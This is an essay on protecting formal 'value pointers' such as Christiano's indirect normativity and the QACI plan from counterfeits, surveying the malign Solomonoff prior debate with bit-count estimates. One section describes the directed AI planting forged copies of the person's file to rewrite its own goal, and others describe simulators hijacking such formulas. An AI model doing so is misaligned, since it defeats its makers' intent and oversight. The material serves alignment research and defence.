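# Protecting a formal pointer to a person from counterfeits

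## How a formula can point at a person, and how a counterfeit can answer instead

A value pointer is a formula that defines an AI's goal by reference to what a particular person would say or decide. The idea comes from AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has managed to write out human values in full as a mathematical goal, and a powerful AI that pursued an incomplete version could do great harm. With a value pointer, designers leave the task of working out those values to the person. The formula contains data that identify the person, a hypothetical setting in which they can think at length, and a rule that turns their conclusion into the AI's goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity.

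Such a formula cannot use the person's name, because names mean nothing in mathematics. It has to start from identifying data, the recorded bits that the person left behind, and search for explanations of where those bits came from. There are always many explanations. Most of the weight may go to the real person, but some may go to a counterfeit, an explanation that fits the data just as well but whose answers another agent has chosen. If counterfeits hold enough weight, the AI will serve that agent even though its reasoning is sound, and making the AI more capable would only make it follow the wrong answer more exactly.

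Take an invented researcher, Judith Marsh. A laboratory scans her brain and stores the scan. The same morning her computer writes a one-gigabyte file of random bits, which she looks at and keeps. The AI's makers put the scan and the file into a formula and define the AI's goal as whatever Marsh would say should be done after a year of thought. The year never takes place. Marsh goes home, and the AI has to work out from the formula what she would have said. (The details of her case, and all numbers attached to it, are illustrative.)

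### Weighing explanations by their length

The usual tool for the search is the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. It is a probability distribution over data. Fix a universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. The weight of a piece of data x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing out p by tossing a fair coin once for each bit, so every added bit halves a program's weight. By convention no program is the opening stretch of a longer one, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

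Suppose that only two programs reproduce some data, one 300 bits long and the other 310. Both weights are tiny, but the shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. Excluding the programs that fail to reproduce the data leaves the shorter one with about 99.9% of the remaining weight. If the two disagree about the next bit, the prediction favors the shorter one's answer by about 1,000 to 1. Further data will not change the programs' relative weights as long as both keep fitting. But 1,024 different 310-bit programs that all lead to the same prediction would together have as much weight as the single 300-bit program.

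Such figures need caution because no algorithm computes the universal prior exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever without printing it. The lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer. One such computer can imitate another after reading a fixed translation program, so changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any data. That constant soon stops mattering for predicting a long stream of observations, but it could matter a good deal for a value pointer, which makes one choice from one fixed body of data. A few dozen bits might reverse the ranking of the real person and a counterfeit.

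A hypothesis here is a program that reproduces the identifying data. The natural hypothesis for Marsh has two parts. The first computes a universe with our laws of physics from its initial state. The second picks out a place and time in that universe and translates what is there, such as the magnetic state of a certain disk, into bits. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour consists essentially of that description, which contains nothing about the human in particular. So a search for short programs may well find one that simulates a whole universe, including its other inhabitants, and locates the data within it, rather than one that models a single mind.

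Marsh's random file has no description much shorter than itself, so every hypothesis must include its eight billion bits, either in the program or, in a quantum universe, in the part of the address that selects the branch of history where those bits came up. These bits add the same length to the real and counterfeit hypotheses, so their effect cancels when one divides the hypotheses' weights. The ratio then depends on how the hypotheses differ in the number of bits they need for the physics and for the rest of the address, for which only rough estimates exist.

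### A model of a brain at an unlimited computer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out a pointer of this kind in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without further restriction would not obviously bring about something terrible.

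The construction uses three objects. H is a mathematical model of one human, which takes what the person would see as input and outputs what they would do. The formula obtains H by searching for programs that account for brain data. T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed, and the formula connects H to it as if the person were sitting at a terminal. U is the number produced when their interaction ends, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

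An AI can influence a number fixed by a mathematical definition because the person at the terminal has enough computing power to simulate the outside world, including the AI, and can base the number on how the AI behaves. Marsh's scan would fix H. The hypothetical Marsh could use T to build herself a pleasant place to live and simulated colleagues to work with. After a year or much longer, she would settle on a standard for the AI's conduct and return a number accordingly. No machine has to carry out this process. Anyone who knows Marsh can tell without a simulation that she would not approve of torture, and an AI that knew her as well could infer the same or ask her.

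*human minds are fragile*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a brain may be too delicate for this treatment. A tumour or a small dose of LSD can transform someone's moral judgement, so finding the simplest description that still behaves like the person could be as hard as teaching an AI human values directly. A reply beneath the essay, evidently by Christiano, describes H as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior" of a human in a box. It argues that if small errors in a model change its behaviour a great deal, observations of the person will quickly eliminate the faulty models. This is a good answer to the worry about accidental errors, but it doesn't rule out a counterfeit, which reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly.

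According to the same reply, later ideas have mostly superseded the boxed human, and the other half of the proposal is more important. That half extrapolates a person's values by working out what the person would actually do in a favourable environment. Christiano calls it "explicit" extrapolation, and the next design still uses it.

### A stored question and a hypothetical one

Tamsin Leake, in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, keeps the long reflection but drops the model of a brain. The formula at the centre of QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) points at computer files instead. Some time before the AI's launch, a person generates a random file of several gigabytes and immediately reads it. In reality the file will hold noise, and nothing more happens. If it had held a legible question, the person would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer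 in a second file. The formula locates the first file, replaces it with a question in a hypothetical version of history, computes the physics forward from there, and extracts the contents of the second file.

Leake and Persson's formal statement of the scheme uses two programs to find and replace the file. The program f splits the complete state of a universe into the file and everything else. The program g combines everything else with any file of the same length into a complete state. For every possible file of that length, f must recover the file that g inserted. This prevents f from returning a stored copy of Marsh's file regardless of what the world contains. The formula gives more weight to short pairs of programs and to altered histories that share much of their past with the real one, and less weight to slow pairs.

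A short answer could turn up by chance all over a universe, so the person also attaches a signature to identify it. The person computes the signature by applying a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, to the answer and the question together. The function is deliberately demanding to compute. Leake and Persson provisionally set the signature's length at 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. Among the matching files, the formula selects those closest in time to the question, which is meant to exclude files that an attacker planted later.

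The first question that the formula inserts is a request for a good way to score actions. A week is a short time for that, so the answer may be a mathematical expression that calls the procedure again with a new question. Notes carry over from one hypothetical week to the next, and several weeks can run in parallel so that an accident in one (Leake mentions the person being hit by a truck) does not spoil the result. Marsh's year of thought would be a chain of about fifty such weeks. The final result is a function that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI returns one action with a high score and then halts. Leake expects that action to be the construction of a better AI.

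Christiano's pointer runs a model of the person in surroundings that the formula specifies, whereas QACI leaves the person in the physical world and changes one file. Both are vulnerable because they depend on the person's response to a situation that was never recorded. The recordings behind H show a human in ordinary circumstances, but the formula gives H an unlimited computer. In QACI, the formula replaces the noise in Marsh's file with a question she never recorded an answer to. A hypothesis can therefore match every recorded bit and still give any response at all in the unrecorded situation. In weather forecasting, the next day's observations would expose such a hypothesis, but here there will be no later observations because the year of thought never takes place.

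### Accidents and attacks

Leake divides the ways of finding the wrong file into "naive" and "adversarial" mislocations. A naive mislocation is an accidental match. Leake's example is a "Boltzmann blob", a copy of the data formed by random fluctuation somewhere in a universe. If the formula inserts a question there, the result is garbage.

Leake hopes that accidental mislocations will do little damage, because QACI takes a weighted average of the scoring functions from all locations. Suppose that the real Marsh holds 60% of the weight and gives a good action 0.9 and a bad one 0.2. Accidental mislocations hold the other 40%, and their scores are unrelated to either action and average 0.5 on both. The good action wins by 0.74 to 0.32. If that 40% instead belongs to a counterfeit whose author wants the bad action, and who scores it 1 and the good action 0, the good action wins by only 0.54 to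 0.52. If the counterfeit's share rises to 42%, the bad action wins.

The hope depends on the accidents being unrelated to one another. That seems fair for random fluctuations, but less so for a systematic mistake, such as a simple pair of programs that reads the wrong part of the disk in many hypotheses. The formula's rescaling also weakens the hope. Leake and Persson make the weights of the scoring functions at each question's location add up to 1, so as not to penalise a location merely because its answer is hard to find. As a side effect, a wrong location where almost nothing makes sense as a scoring function still counts in full, with all its weight on whatever does make sense. The AI also searches an enormous number of actions for the best score, which makes it good at finding the few that score well because of leftover noise.

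In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges for the formula to find the agent's version of the data. The errors all push in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. The agent can also study the formula and adapt to it. If the formula gives short programs more weight, the agent will make its copy easy to describe, and if the formula requires a signature, the agent will compute one. A longer random file makes accidental matches rarer, but an agent who already has the file can copy a long one almost as easily as a short one.

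Some failures fall outside this division and are not counterfeits in the sense used here, because the formula has found the right person. One of the open problems Leake lists for QACI is that somebody might launch a hostile AI during the hypothetical week, and that AI would then write the answer. Christiano's design has a similar weakness, since a person with an unlimited computer could run a dangerous program on it. Better identification would not help in either case. Marsh would have to take precautions inside the hypothetical.

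### Who could forge an answer

Leake's list of likely attackers includes alien superintelligences, hostile AI from Earth and AI that QACI itself might produce. The aliens might live in our universe or in universes that, as far as anyone knows, exist only as programs in the prior. A forgery from another universe needs different physics, while one from our own needs only a different address. This difference matters when comparing their weights in bits.

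The universal prior gives some weight to every computable universe, and intelligent life presumably arises in some of them. Those beings could reason that people elsewhere make important decisions by consulting a universal prior. They could then simulate worlds like ours, find Judith Marsh's scan and random file, and write both at a conspicuous spot in their own universe, followed by answers they choose. A program that computes their universe and reads that spot would then reproduce the identifying data. If it is shorter than the program that leads to the real Marsh, it gets more weight. The simulators have some advantage because they can choose a spot with a short address, while Marsh saved her file wherever her computer happened to put it.

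In December 2011, four months before publishing his own pointer, Christiano warned that a simulator with far greater resources than the person it simulates can control what a formula reads as that person's behaviour. If it can also alter the simulated surroundings, it can do so without the person noticing. An agent that knows about attempts to specify its behaviour may also shape its output because of them. Christiano thought that changing the measure of complexity or using more specific models of computation might deal with one or another of these problems, but he did not see a general solution.

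Physical counterfeits can also be made in our own universe. A distant civilisation, or a hostile AI on Earth, could manufacture duplicates of Marsh's disk and attach machinery that inspects the file and, if it finds a question there, writes an answer that suits the builder. A hypothesis that leads to such a duplicate describes our physics correctly and is wrong only about the location. The builder can also make many duplicates, and by the same arithmetic as with the 1,024 longer programs, many slightly less probable locations can together outweigh a single more probable one.

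An AI on Earth might steal Marsh's file, but distant aliens would have to obtain it some other way. Leake raises one possibility but leaves it for someone with a better grasp of physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a random event occurs in some branch of history, so aliens who produced random files would produce Marsh's file in some branch. That branch would be extremely rare, but this isn't reassuring, because the real file, if it also came from quantum noise, exists only in branches that are just as rare.

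The last attacker is the AI that the formula is supposed to direct. It does not need to guess the identifying data, because its own goal contains them. If the formula searches the whole history of the universe, including the AI's future, the AI could fill its surroundings with easily located copies of Marsh's file, each paired with an answer that gives full marks to something easy to achieve. The forged copies would change the quantity that the AI maximises, so making them is a good move by the standard its makers wrote down. The AI would not need to deceive or threaten the real Marsh, or be hostile towards her. QACI's main protection is to require that the question and answer predate the AI. That protection is only as good as the formula's ability to identify when the AI began, and it does not stop simulators, who can write out a history with its events in the proper order.

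## Estimating the threat in bits

The danger from simulators depends on how much weight their forgeries hold compared with the real Marsh. In 2016, five years after his first warning, Christiano argued in a blog post that such forgeries probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses it for an important decision. People call his reasoning the malign prior argument, because a malign prior is one in which counterfeits hold enough weight to steer important predictions. Nobody has settled whether the argument is right, and most of the dispute is about counting bits.

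### How a simple universe could produce a forged answer

Christiano imagined people who give the prior a camera's recorded bits and use it to predict the next ones. The natural program for those bits is fairly long, though a shorter one may exist. After computing a universe like ours, the natural program still has to specify Earth among the planets, then one camera on Earth, then how that camera turns light into bits.

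One candidate computes a different universe with very simple laws. Christiano expected that Turing machines, a standard model of a computer that works along a tape by following a table of rules, could support rich physics with only two to four internal states. If such a universe runs long enough, life may evolve in it, spread, and come to control most of it. The program needs to contain only the laws and the starting state, because the living things appear when it runs.

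Once the inhabitants have worked out their own laws, they can estimate which places a short program is most likely to read. Like the simulators described earlier, they can then write Marsh's scan and file in those places, followed by answers of their choice.

Mark Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a program which predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than an honest one. It would be longer if it contained an instruction to switch, but here the inhabitants plan the switch, and their plan follows from laws and a starting state that the program contains anyway.

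Unlikely steps in the story also do little to reduce the threat. If only one civilisation in a thousand attempts the scheme, the counterfeits' total weight falls by a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. Christiano thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, those such civilisations control start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. That is a penalty of less than about 20 or 30 bits, which is small compared with the length of a description that locates one disk on one planet.

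### The two descriptions side by side

Let R be the number of bits needed to reach the real Marsh's data, and F the number needed to reach a forgery:

R = K(laws) + K(start | laws) + K(address of Marsh's disk | laws, start)

F = K(laws′) + K(start′ | laws′) + K(address of the forgery | laws′, start′)

K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, and primed symbols refer to the simulators' universe. Both descriptions also include the eight billion bits of the random file, which cancel. The forgery then has 2^(R − F) times the weight of the real Marsh, so R − F is the forgery's advantage in bits.

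Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a version of this sum by the computer engineer Wei Dai. In Dai's example, people in one universe, Predictoria, use the prior, and the simulators live in another, Adversaria. Dai assumes that both universes have the same deterministic laws, so the first terms cancel. Adversaria's civilisation has spread through its universe and built a trillion full-scale physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If Adversaria's starting state is about as simple as Predictoria's, and the address of one replica is about as long as the address of the original planet, then each replica has about the same weight as the original. A trillion is about 2^40, so together the replicas outweigh the original by about 40 bits.

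The replicas' weights add up like those of the 1,024 longer programs in the earlier example. Dai also assumes that civilisations at Predictoria's stage fairly often go on to behave like Adversaria. If only one in a thousand does, the lead falls from 40 bits to 30.

The 40 bits should not be counted unconditionally. In a comment, Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations give a civilisation a trillion times the weight that one would. Suppose, for example, that an ordinary place in Adversaria has a 100-bit address. One replica at an ordinary place adds 100 bits to the description, and a trillion replicas at ordinary places together have the weight of a single 60-bit address. But a single replica at a landmark with a 45-bit address outweighs them all. The weights of all addresses within a universe also add up to at most 1, so copying can never recover more bits than the address added.

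The lead also depends on how narrowly the simulators can target a world. Dai's trillion replicas are all of the same world. If the simulators instead built one replica of each of a trillion worlds, Marsh's world would get only one and the lead would disappear.

### The anthropic update

If the simulators devote one part in 1,024 of their forgeries to Marsh, singling her out adds 10 bits to her counterfeit. More generally, let C be the number of bits needed to specify simulators who write forgeries where the program will read them, and let T be the number needed to single out Marsh among their targets. Then F = C + T. If the simulators picked targets in proportion to the weights in the universal prior, they would pick Marsh only as often as the prior does. T would then equal R, and the counterfeit would need C more bits than the genuine pointer.

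Simulators can do better because they know what a forgery is for. The anthropic update is the advantage an agent gains by taking into account that someone is feeding the data to a predictor and using the predictions for decisions. The universal prior assumes nothing of the kind. As Wyeth points out, it allows that observations might come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, and a program for the real Marsh needs extra bits to exclude those places. Simulators never bother with dust clouds, because no one there makes decisions. Writing S for the bits they save in this way, S = R − T, gives

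lead of the counterfeit = R − F = S − C.

So the counterfeit is ahead exactly when the anthropic update saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators.

The published values of S are guesses. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal computer on which the simulators' own universe has a short description. By ignoring all the others, the simulators save 20 to 30 bits. If about one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing, they save another 10 bits. Christiano, in a discussion of his argument, estimated that aiming at a camera that a robot relies on, rather than at an arbitrary place on Earth, gives an advantage of a factor of about a quadrillion, or 50 bits.

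For C, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such a universe. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest, since nobody has shown that a pattern so small can give rise to intelligence. The full range spans nearly 8,000 bits, far more than any saving in the previous paragraph.

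Xu compares these bytes with the observations that reveal the use of the prior, the importance of the decision and the choice of universal computer, which Xu estimates carry at least a megabyte of information. Much of any such record is detail that the simulators can't infer from the purpose of the forgery and have to get right like anyone else. Marsh's random file, for example, is a thousand times larger than Xu's megabyte, and knowing what it is for doesn't help anyone guess any of it. If the simulators could infer all of Xu's megabyte from the purpose of the forgery, C would hardly matter.

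Wyeth gives a reason to think that the lead cannot be large. A program for the real Marsh could also exclude stars and dust by looking only at places with intelligent life, if it had a short description of intelligence. Adversaria supplies one, because intelligent life fills it. The real hypothesis can therefore include Adversaria's laws, use them to recognise intelligence, and then find the real disk without letting Adversaria's inhabitants influence the answer. This adds roughly the length of Adversaria's laws, which the counterfeit also has to include. The argument limits the part of S that comes from recognising intelligent observers, but it doesn't obviously limit the part that comes from recognising important decisions or from a favourable universal computer.

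### Whether simulators could find the right place

The computer scientist Michael Cohen objected that simulators would not know where to write. In a formal model, a universe unfolds on a Turing machine's work tapes, and the machine prints its results on a separate tape that never affects the others. The inhabitants therefore cannot learn which features of their world the machine prints, however long they study its physics. For every machine that prints a 1 in some circumstance, another machine of the same length prints a 0. Cohen concluded that a beacon at a conspicuous spot is no more likely to reach the output than anything else. To affect the output, a civilisation would have to reshape the largest and most complex features of its society, which most of its members would resist.

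Christiano replied that the uncertainty affects both sides. Swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of both the real camera's program and the forgery's. A rule that reads the magnetic state of a hard drive on a moving planet is extremely awkward and needs many more instructions than the physics does. The simulators only have to satisfy a set of rules whose combined weight exceeds that of the rules leading to the real disk, so they don't have to identify the one true rule. They can write in many places at once and ignore the rules they cannot affect. Christiano granted that the real camera comes earlier in history, in a world with less going on, which favours it under a rule such as reading the first interesting structure, but he thought the effect was small.

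The reply seems right as far as it goes. Cohen's objection would be decisive if the real Marsh had a natural output channel, but her disk is as arbitrary a place as any. It turns a claim of impossibility into a cost, and Cohen went on to estimate that cost:

| What the counterfeit needs | Cohen's point estimate |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits |
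| The inhabitants guess well which output they can control | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate the data of decision-makers | 15 bits |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits |
| Total | 96 bits |

Cohen later lowered the third entry to 25 bits, which brings the total to 81. These point estimates have wide ranges, and the third originally ranged from 18 to 150 bits. Cohen estimated only 30 bits for a program that makes the anthropic update itself and contains no living beings. The last two rows imply that about one civilisation in a million attempts the scheme, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

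### Whether they would try

The commenter X4vier doubted that the scheme would be worth the effort. Simulators would have to search through all kinds of universes for people using the prior, and perhaps simulate their own universe to find usable places. They would gain a small influence over someone's beliefs and share it with rivals who want the opposite. They might prefer to use their computing power on things they value directly.

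Christiano answered that most civilisations can decline to interfere without changing the result much. If 90% of them do, the counterfeits lose only 3.3 bits. Competition among simulators doesn't remove the threat either. While few of them interfere, each can gain a lot of influence, which attracts more. By the time enough have joined to make each one's influence small, together they already hold most of the weight. More importantly, he conceded that some data are hard to predict without an exact simulation of history, which may take a great deal of computation. He thought that the true prior, conditioned on real data, might therefore be benign, though an agent that only reasons about the prior might not be able to tell.

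That concession matters for Marsh, whose scan and file are exact records. But simulators with a large lead can act less often and lose little of their share. If they hold 1,000 times the real hypothesis's weight and act in only half of the cases, the ratio falls to 500, and their share of the total falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. Their benefit can therefore fall by much less than their effort, although Cohen thought that acting at random would reduce both in proportion.

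The blogger nostalgebraist argued that simulators living inside a program cannot compute the universal prior, because no program can, and so they cannot simulate anyone who does. At best they will find people using a computable substitute. A substitute that works in practice would give more weight to fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe before it reaches the forgery is very slow. The simulators could then influence the true prior, which nobody runs, but not the substitute that people rely on. Also, if the substitute runs the simulators' own universe, their simulation of its users contains a slower copy of themselves, so they learn which place the substitute reads only after the time to write there has passed.

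A defender of the argument replied that approximate knowledge is enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals would win its trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that small errors may grow when each estimate contains a cruder estimate of the same thing, and the two did not resolve this.

The point about practical substitutes has less force for a value pointer, because Marsh's formula uses the universal prior itself. Slow programs therefore keep their full weight unless the makers add a penalty for running time. The objection still gives reason to doubt that the simulators have a motive. They gain nothing unless an AI can estimate the formula's result well enough for their forgeries to change what it does. They must also be willing to act because a distant AI will reason about them, even if it never simulates them.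 Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no civilisation thinks this way.

In a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but denied that this is a big deal. According to a comment under David Matolcsi's essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), the more copies of the predictor there are, the closer the number of bits needed to pick out a universe comes to the number needed to pick out a particular user within it. With infinitely many uses, the two numbers are equal. In the notation above, more users mean more targets, so T rises and the saving S shrinks. This would help Marsh if formulas like hers were common across universes, but if they are rare, each one attracts more of the simulators' attention.

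Wyeth lists several conditions that Adversaria must meet together. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without being described in the program, because such a description would be better used to find the predictor directly. Life must evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never reach, and they must have a lot of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes that they cannot fully simulate. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and it must be possible to reason about Adversaria from there.

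Some of these demands are weaker than they look. Very large numbers can have short descriptions, and a program can start reading when a rare pattern appears at a chosen spot, which lets the inhabitants decide when it begins. A long list of demands also doesn't necessarily add up to many bits. If Adversaria had to meet five independent conditions, each true in one universe out of ten, the total would be about 17 bits. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but concludes that Adversaria would not drastically outweigh the alternatives, and guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

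Before changing position, Wyeth rejected the argument, saying that a predictor which takes simulations seriously is reasoning well. That defence would not protect a value pointer even if it were correct, because the makers would still want Marsh's answer if most copies of her data were in simulations.

### The argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi argues that the problem does not depend on the universal prior, so choosing a different prior may not avoid it. In the essay's example, humanity asks a superintelligent and honest oracle whether its president will, in ten years, approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But simulations of such a pivotal moment take few resources, and millions of them might exist for every real one. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that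 the simulators more likely share the aliens' values than humanity's. Such simulators would show the president approving after a surrender and disapproving after a war. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the real humans follow its advice.

In Matolcsi's version, the simulators' weight comes from the number of simulations they run, whereas in Christiano's, one simulation at an easily described place might be enough. Matolcsi treats questions about computability and tiny universes as side issues, because the simulators could live in universes much like ours and run more simulations. Wyeth, who was still sceptical of the original argument, called Matolcsi's version a correct generalisation of it, but thought both too informal to rely on.

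Marsh's formula is easier to attack than the oracle because its simulators only have to supply an answer that nobody will check, while the oracle's simulators have to influence a prediction about something that people will later observe. The formula also has the fault that Matolcsi blames most, which is that the humans asked for the probability of a good outcome when they cared about probability weighted by how much depends on the decision. A choice in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same choice in a brief simulation affects very little. A formula that weights each answer only by how well its source explains the data ignores that difference.

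Simulators with different values might cancel one another out. Xu doubts this, because weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may dominate any particular decision. Even the simulators in 100 equally placed universes could agree to act with a 1% chance each, so that one of them usually gets its way. Matolcsi adds that all simulators would gain if humanity ceded power to an AI that estimated the simulators' values and served them on average. If Marsh's counterfeits all recommended building that AI, their answers would reinforce one another.

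An AI might also refuse on principle to be swayed, which would give simulators no reason to target it. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed something like this, and another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide what to ignore. An AI that follows a value pointer is even less able to refuse, because the forged answers are part of the definition of its goal.

### Why good predictions do not protect the answer

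The universal prior has a mathematical guarantee that sounds as if it should rule out such failures. Let p be a program of length ℓ(p) that produces the true data. Because p is one of the terms in the sum that defines M, the prior gives the data a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ(p)), however long the data become. Now score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came next. The losses add up to no more than the length of p:

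Σₜ −log₂ M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ≤ ℓ(p).

If a 300-bit program produces the data, the total loss on an endless stream is at most 300 bits, so the predictor can give the true next bit a probability of 1 in 1,024 no more than 30 times. A similar bound on expected error holds when the source is partly random.

A commenter on Wyeth's post cited a bound of this kind to argue that a version of the predictor that limits program length and running time would behave sanely. The reply was that a deceptive program can stay well within the bound. It can predict accurately for any length of time and make false predictions only on the few occasions that matter, or in hypothetical situations that will probably never occur.

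Marsh's formula is ideal for such a program because her year of thought never takes place, so a counterfeit loses no weight by giving a false account of it. After the recorded data, the bound still permits a loss equal to −log₂ of the real hypothesis's share of the remaining weight. If the real Marsh holds one millionth, that loss is about 20 bits, which is enough for a confident false prediction at the first point where the forged answer differs from hers. In Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, by contrast, a person does think for a year in a sealed room, and the people running the predictor then feed it the person's answer. A counterfeit that had given a different answer would drop out at that point, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

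For the same reason, two reassurances about ordinary prediction don't apply here. Wyeth notes that a program for a simulation must also specify when the simulators intervene. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation, though perhaps very slowly. Dai pointed out that simulators could delay this further by abandoning each simulation after an intervention and starting a new one from an untouched copy. With Marsh there is only one moment to specify, and nobody learns anything afterwards. More recorded data would help only if they added more bits to the counterfeits than to the real Marsh.

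### Opening the ledger

The published estimates do not settle whether the counterfeits are ahead or behind. Subtracting Xu's estimated saving of 30 to 40 bits from Cohen's estimated penalty of 81 to 96 leaves the counterfeits 41 to 66 bits behind. A more pessimistic combination adds Christiano's 50 bits for location to Xu's 20 to 30 for the universal computer, for a saving of 70 to 80 bits. Christiano estimates that specifying the simulators takes a few tens of bits, and if that means 40, the counterfeits are 30 to 40 bits ahead. Neither total deserves much trust, since each combines guesses that people made for different purposes.

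The bit ledger for Marsh therefore starts from three illustrative cases, in which the anthropic update saves 80, 100 or 120 bits. In all three, reaching the real Marsh takes R = 600 bits beyond the shared data, and specifying the simulators takes C = 100 bits.

| Starting case | Bits saved (S) | Length of the counterfeit (F) | Counterfeits' lead | Odds, counterfeits to real | Real Marsh's share |
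|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 80 | 620 | −20 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |
| Level | 100 | 600 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ahead | 120 | 580 | +20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

The lead covers all counterfeits combined, including physical duplicates in our own universe. A 40-bit change in S takes Marsh from near certainty to near irrelevance, though it is only about a fifteenth of the 600 bits needed to find her.

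Defences already fail when the counterfeits are level, with half the weight, since in the earlier example with one good and one bad action, a counterfeit with 42% of the weight was enough to make the bad action win. To bring the counterfeits' share below 1%, the defences must reduce their lead to about −6.6 bits. This means shifting the balance by about 7 bits if the counterfeits start level, and by about 27 if they start 20 bits ahead. For a share below one in a million, the required shifts are 20 and 40 bits.

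A defence's gain is the number of bits it adds to each counterfeit minus the number it adds to the real Marsh, so a rule that adds 30 bits to every counterfeit and 25 to her improves her position by only 5. The gains from two defences add up only when the defences work independently. If the first rule removes all but a thousandth of the counterfeits' weight, it gains about 10 bits, but a second rule that catches only the same counterfeits gains almost nothing more.

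## Choosing the identifying data and fixing its place in time

The makers of Marsh's formula choose which data identify her, and they can also specify where in time those data are located. A long random file protects her well against coincidence, and a rule about time can protect her against the AI itself. Neither measure reduces the weight of simulators who can compute her whole history.

### How many guesses a universe allows

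A random file of n bits matches a given string of the same length elsewhere by accident with probability 2^(−n). A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, so a particular 32-bit pattern should turn up about 1,900 times on a disk full of random bits. For a 400-bit pattern, the expected number is about 3 × 10^(−108).

A forger who cannot read the file faces the same odds. There are 2^n possible files, and N forgeries cover at most N of them, so the chance that one matches Marsh's is at most N/2^n. The forger also has no way to tell whether a guess is right.

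For a forger made of ordinary matter, physics limits N. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, started from a theorem of quantum mechanics by which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Taking all the matter within the cosmic horizon and the whole time since the Big Bang gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ (t/t_P)² ≈ 10^120.

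Here ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light, t the age of the universe, and t_P the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds. By similar reasoning, matter can store about 10^90 bits.

Lloyd drops numerical factors, and the two expressions do not quite agree. With his round values of 10^10 years and 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre, the first gives about 2 × 10^119, or 2^397, and the second about 3 × 10^121, or 2^404. Buono (2026), in *The Observer World*, gets about 10^121 operations, or 2^402. Adding a dozen random bits would more than cover these differences.

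A 400-bit file is therefore a borderline case. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 such files, so 10^120 operations would cover 39% of them if each guess took one operation. If writing each bit takes one operation, coverage falls to about one file in a thousand. A useful forgery also needs a convincing world around the file, and if that takes 10^30 operations (an illustrative figure), coverage falls to about 4 × 10^(−31). Marsh's file has eight billion bits, so enumeration within our universe is hopeless.

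Waiting does not help the forger much either. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that the accelerating expansion of the universe also caps the information any civilisation can process in the future. But all these limits depend on the constants of our physics, and simulators in another universe may have laws that allow unlimited computation.

### Why the real hypothesis pays for the same bits

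The derivation below, which is original, shows that n random bits usually do not push counterfeits down by about n bits, although the chance N/2^n suggests that they should.

If Marsh's file came from quantum noise, the real hypothesis needs n bits to specify the branch of history in which the file came up. Simulators with unlimited computation could run all 2^n branches and write a forgery for each. The laws of their universe contain no information about Marsh's file, but the address also needs n bits to pick out her forgery from the 2^n. The file lengthens both hypotheses equally, so it doesn't strengthen the defence.

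Simulators with limited computation do just as well in total if they guess at random and different branches of their history contain different guesses. If they can cover N files, a share N/2^n of their branches includes Marsh's. Specifying such a branch takes n − log₂ N bits, and selecting her forgery from the N files in that branch takes log₂ N bits, so the total is n bits for every N. With n = 400 and N = 2^390, the two parts are 10 and 390 bits. Even if a simulator writes a single random file, the total is still only 400 bits.

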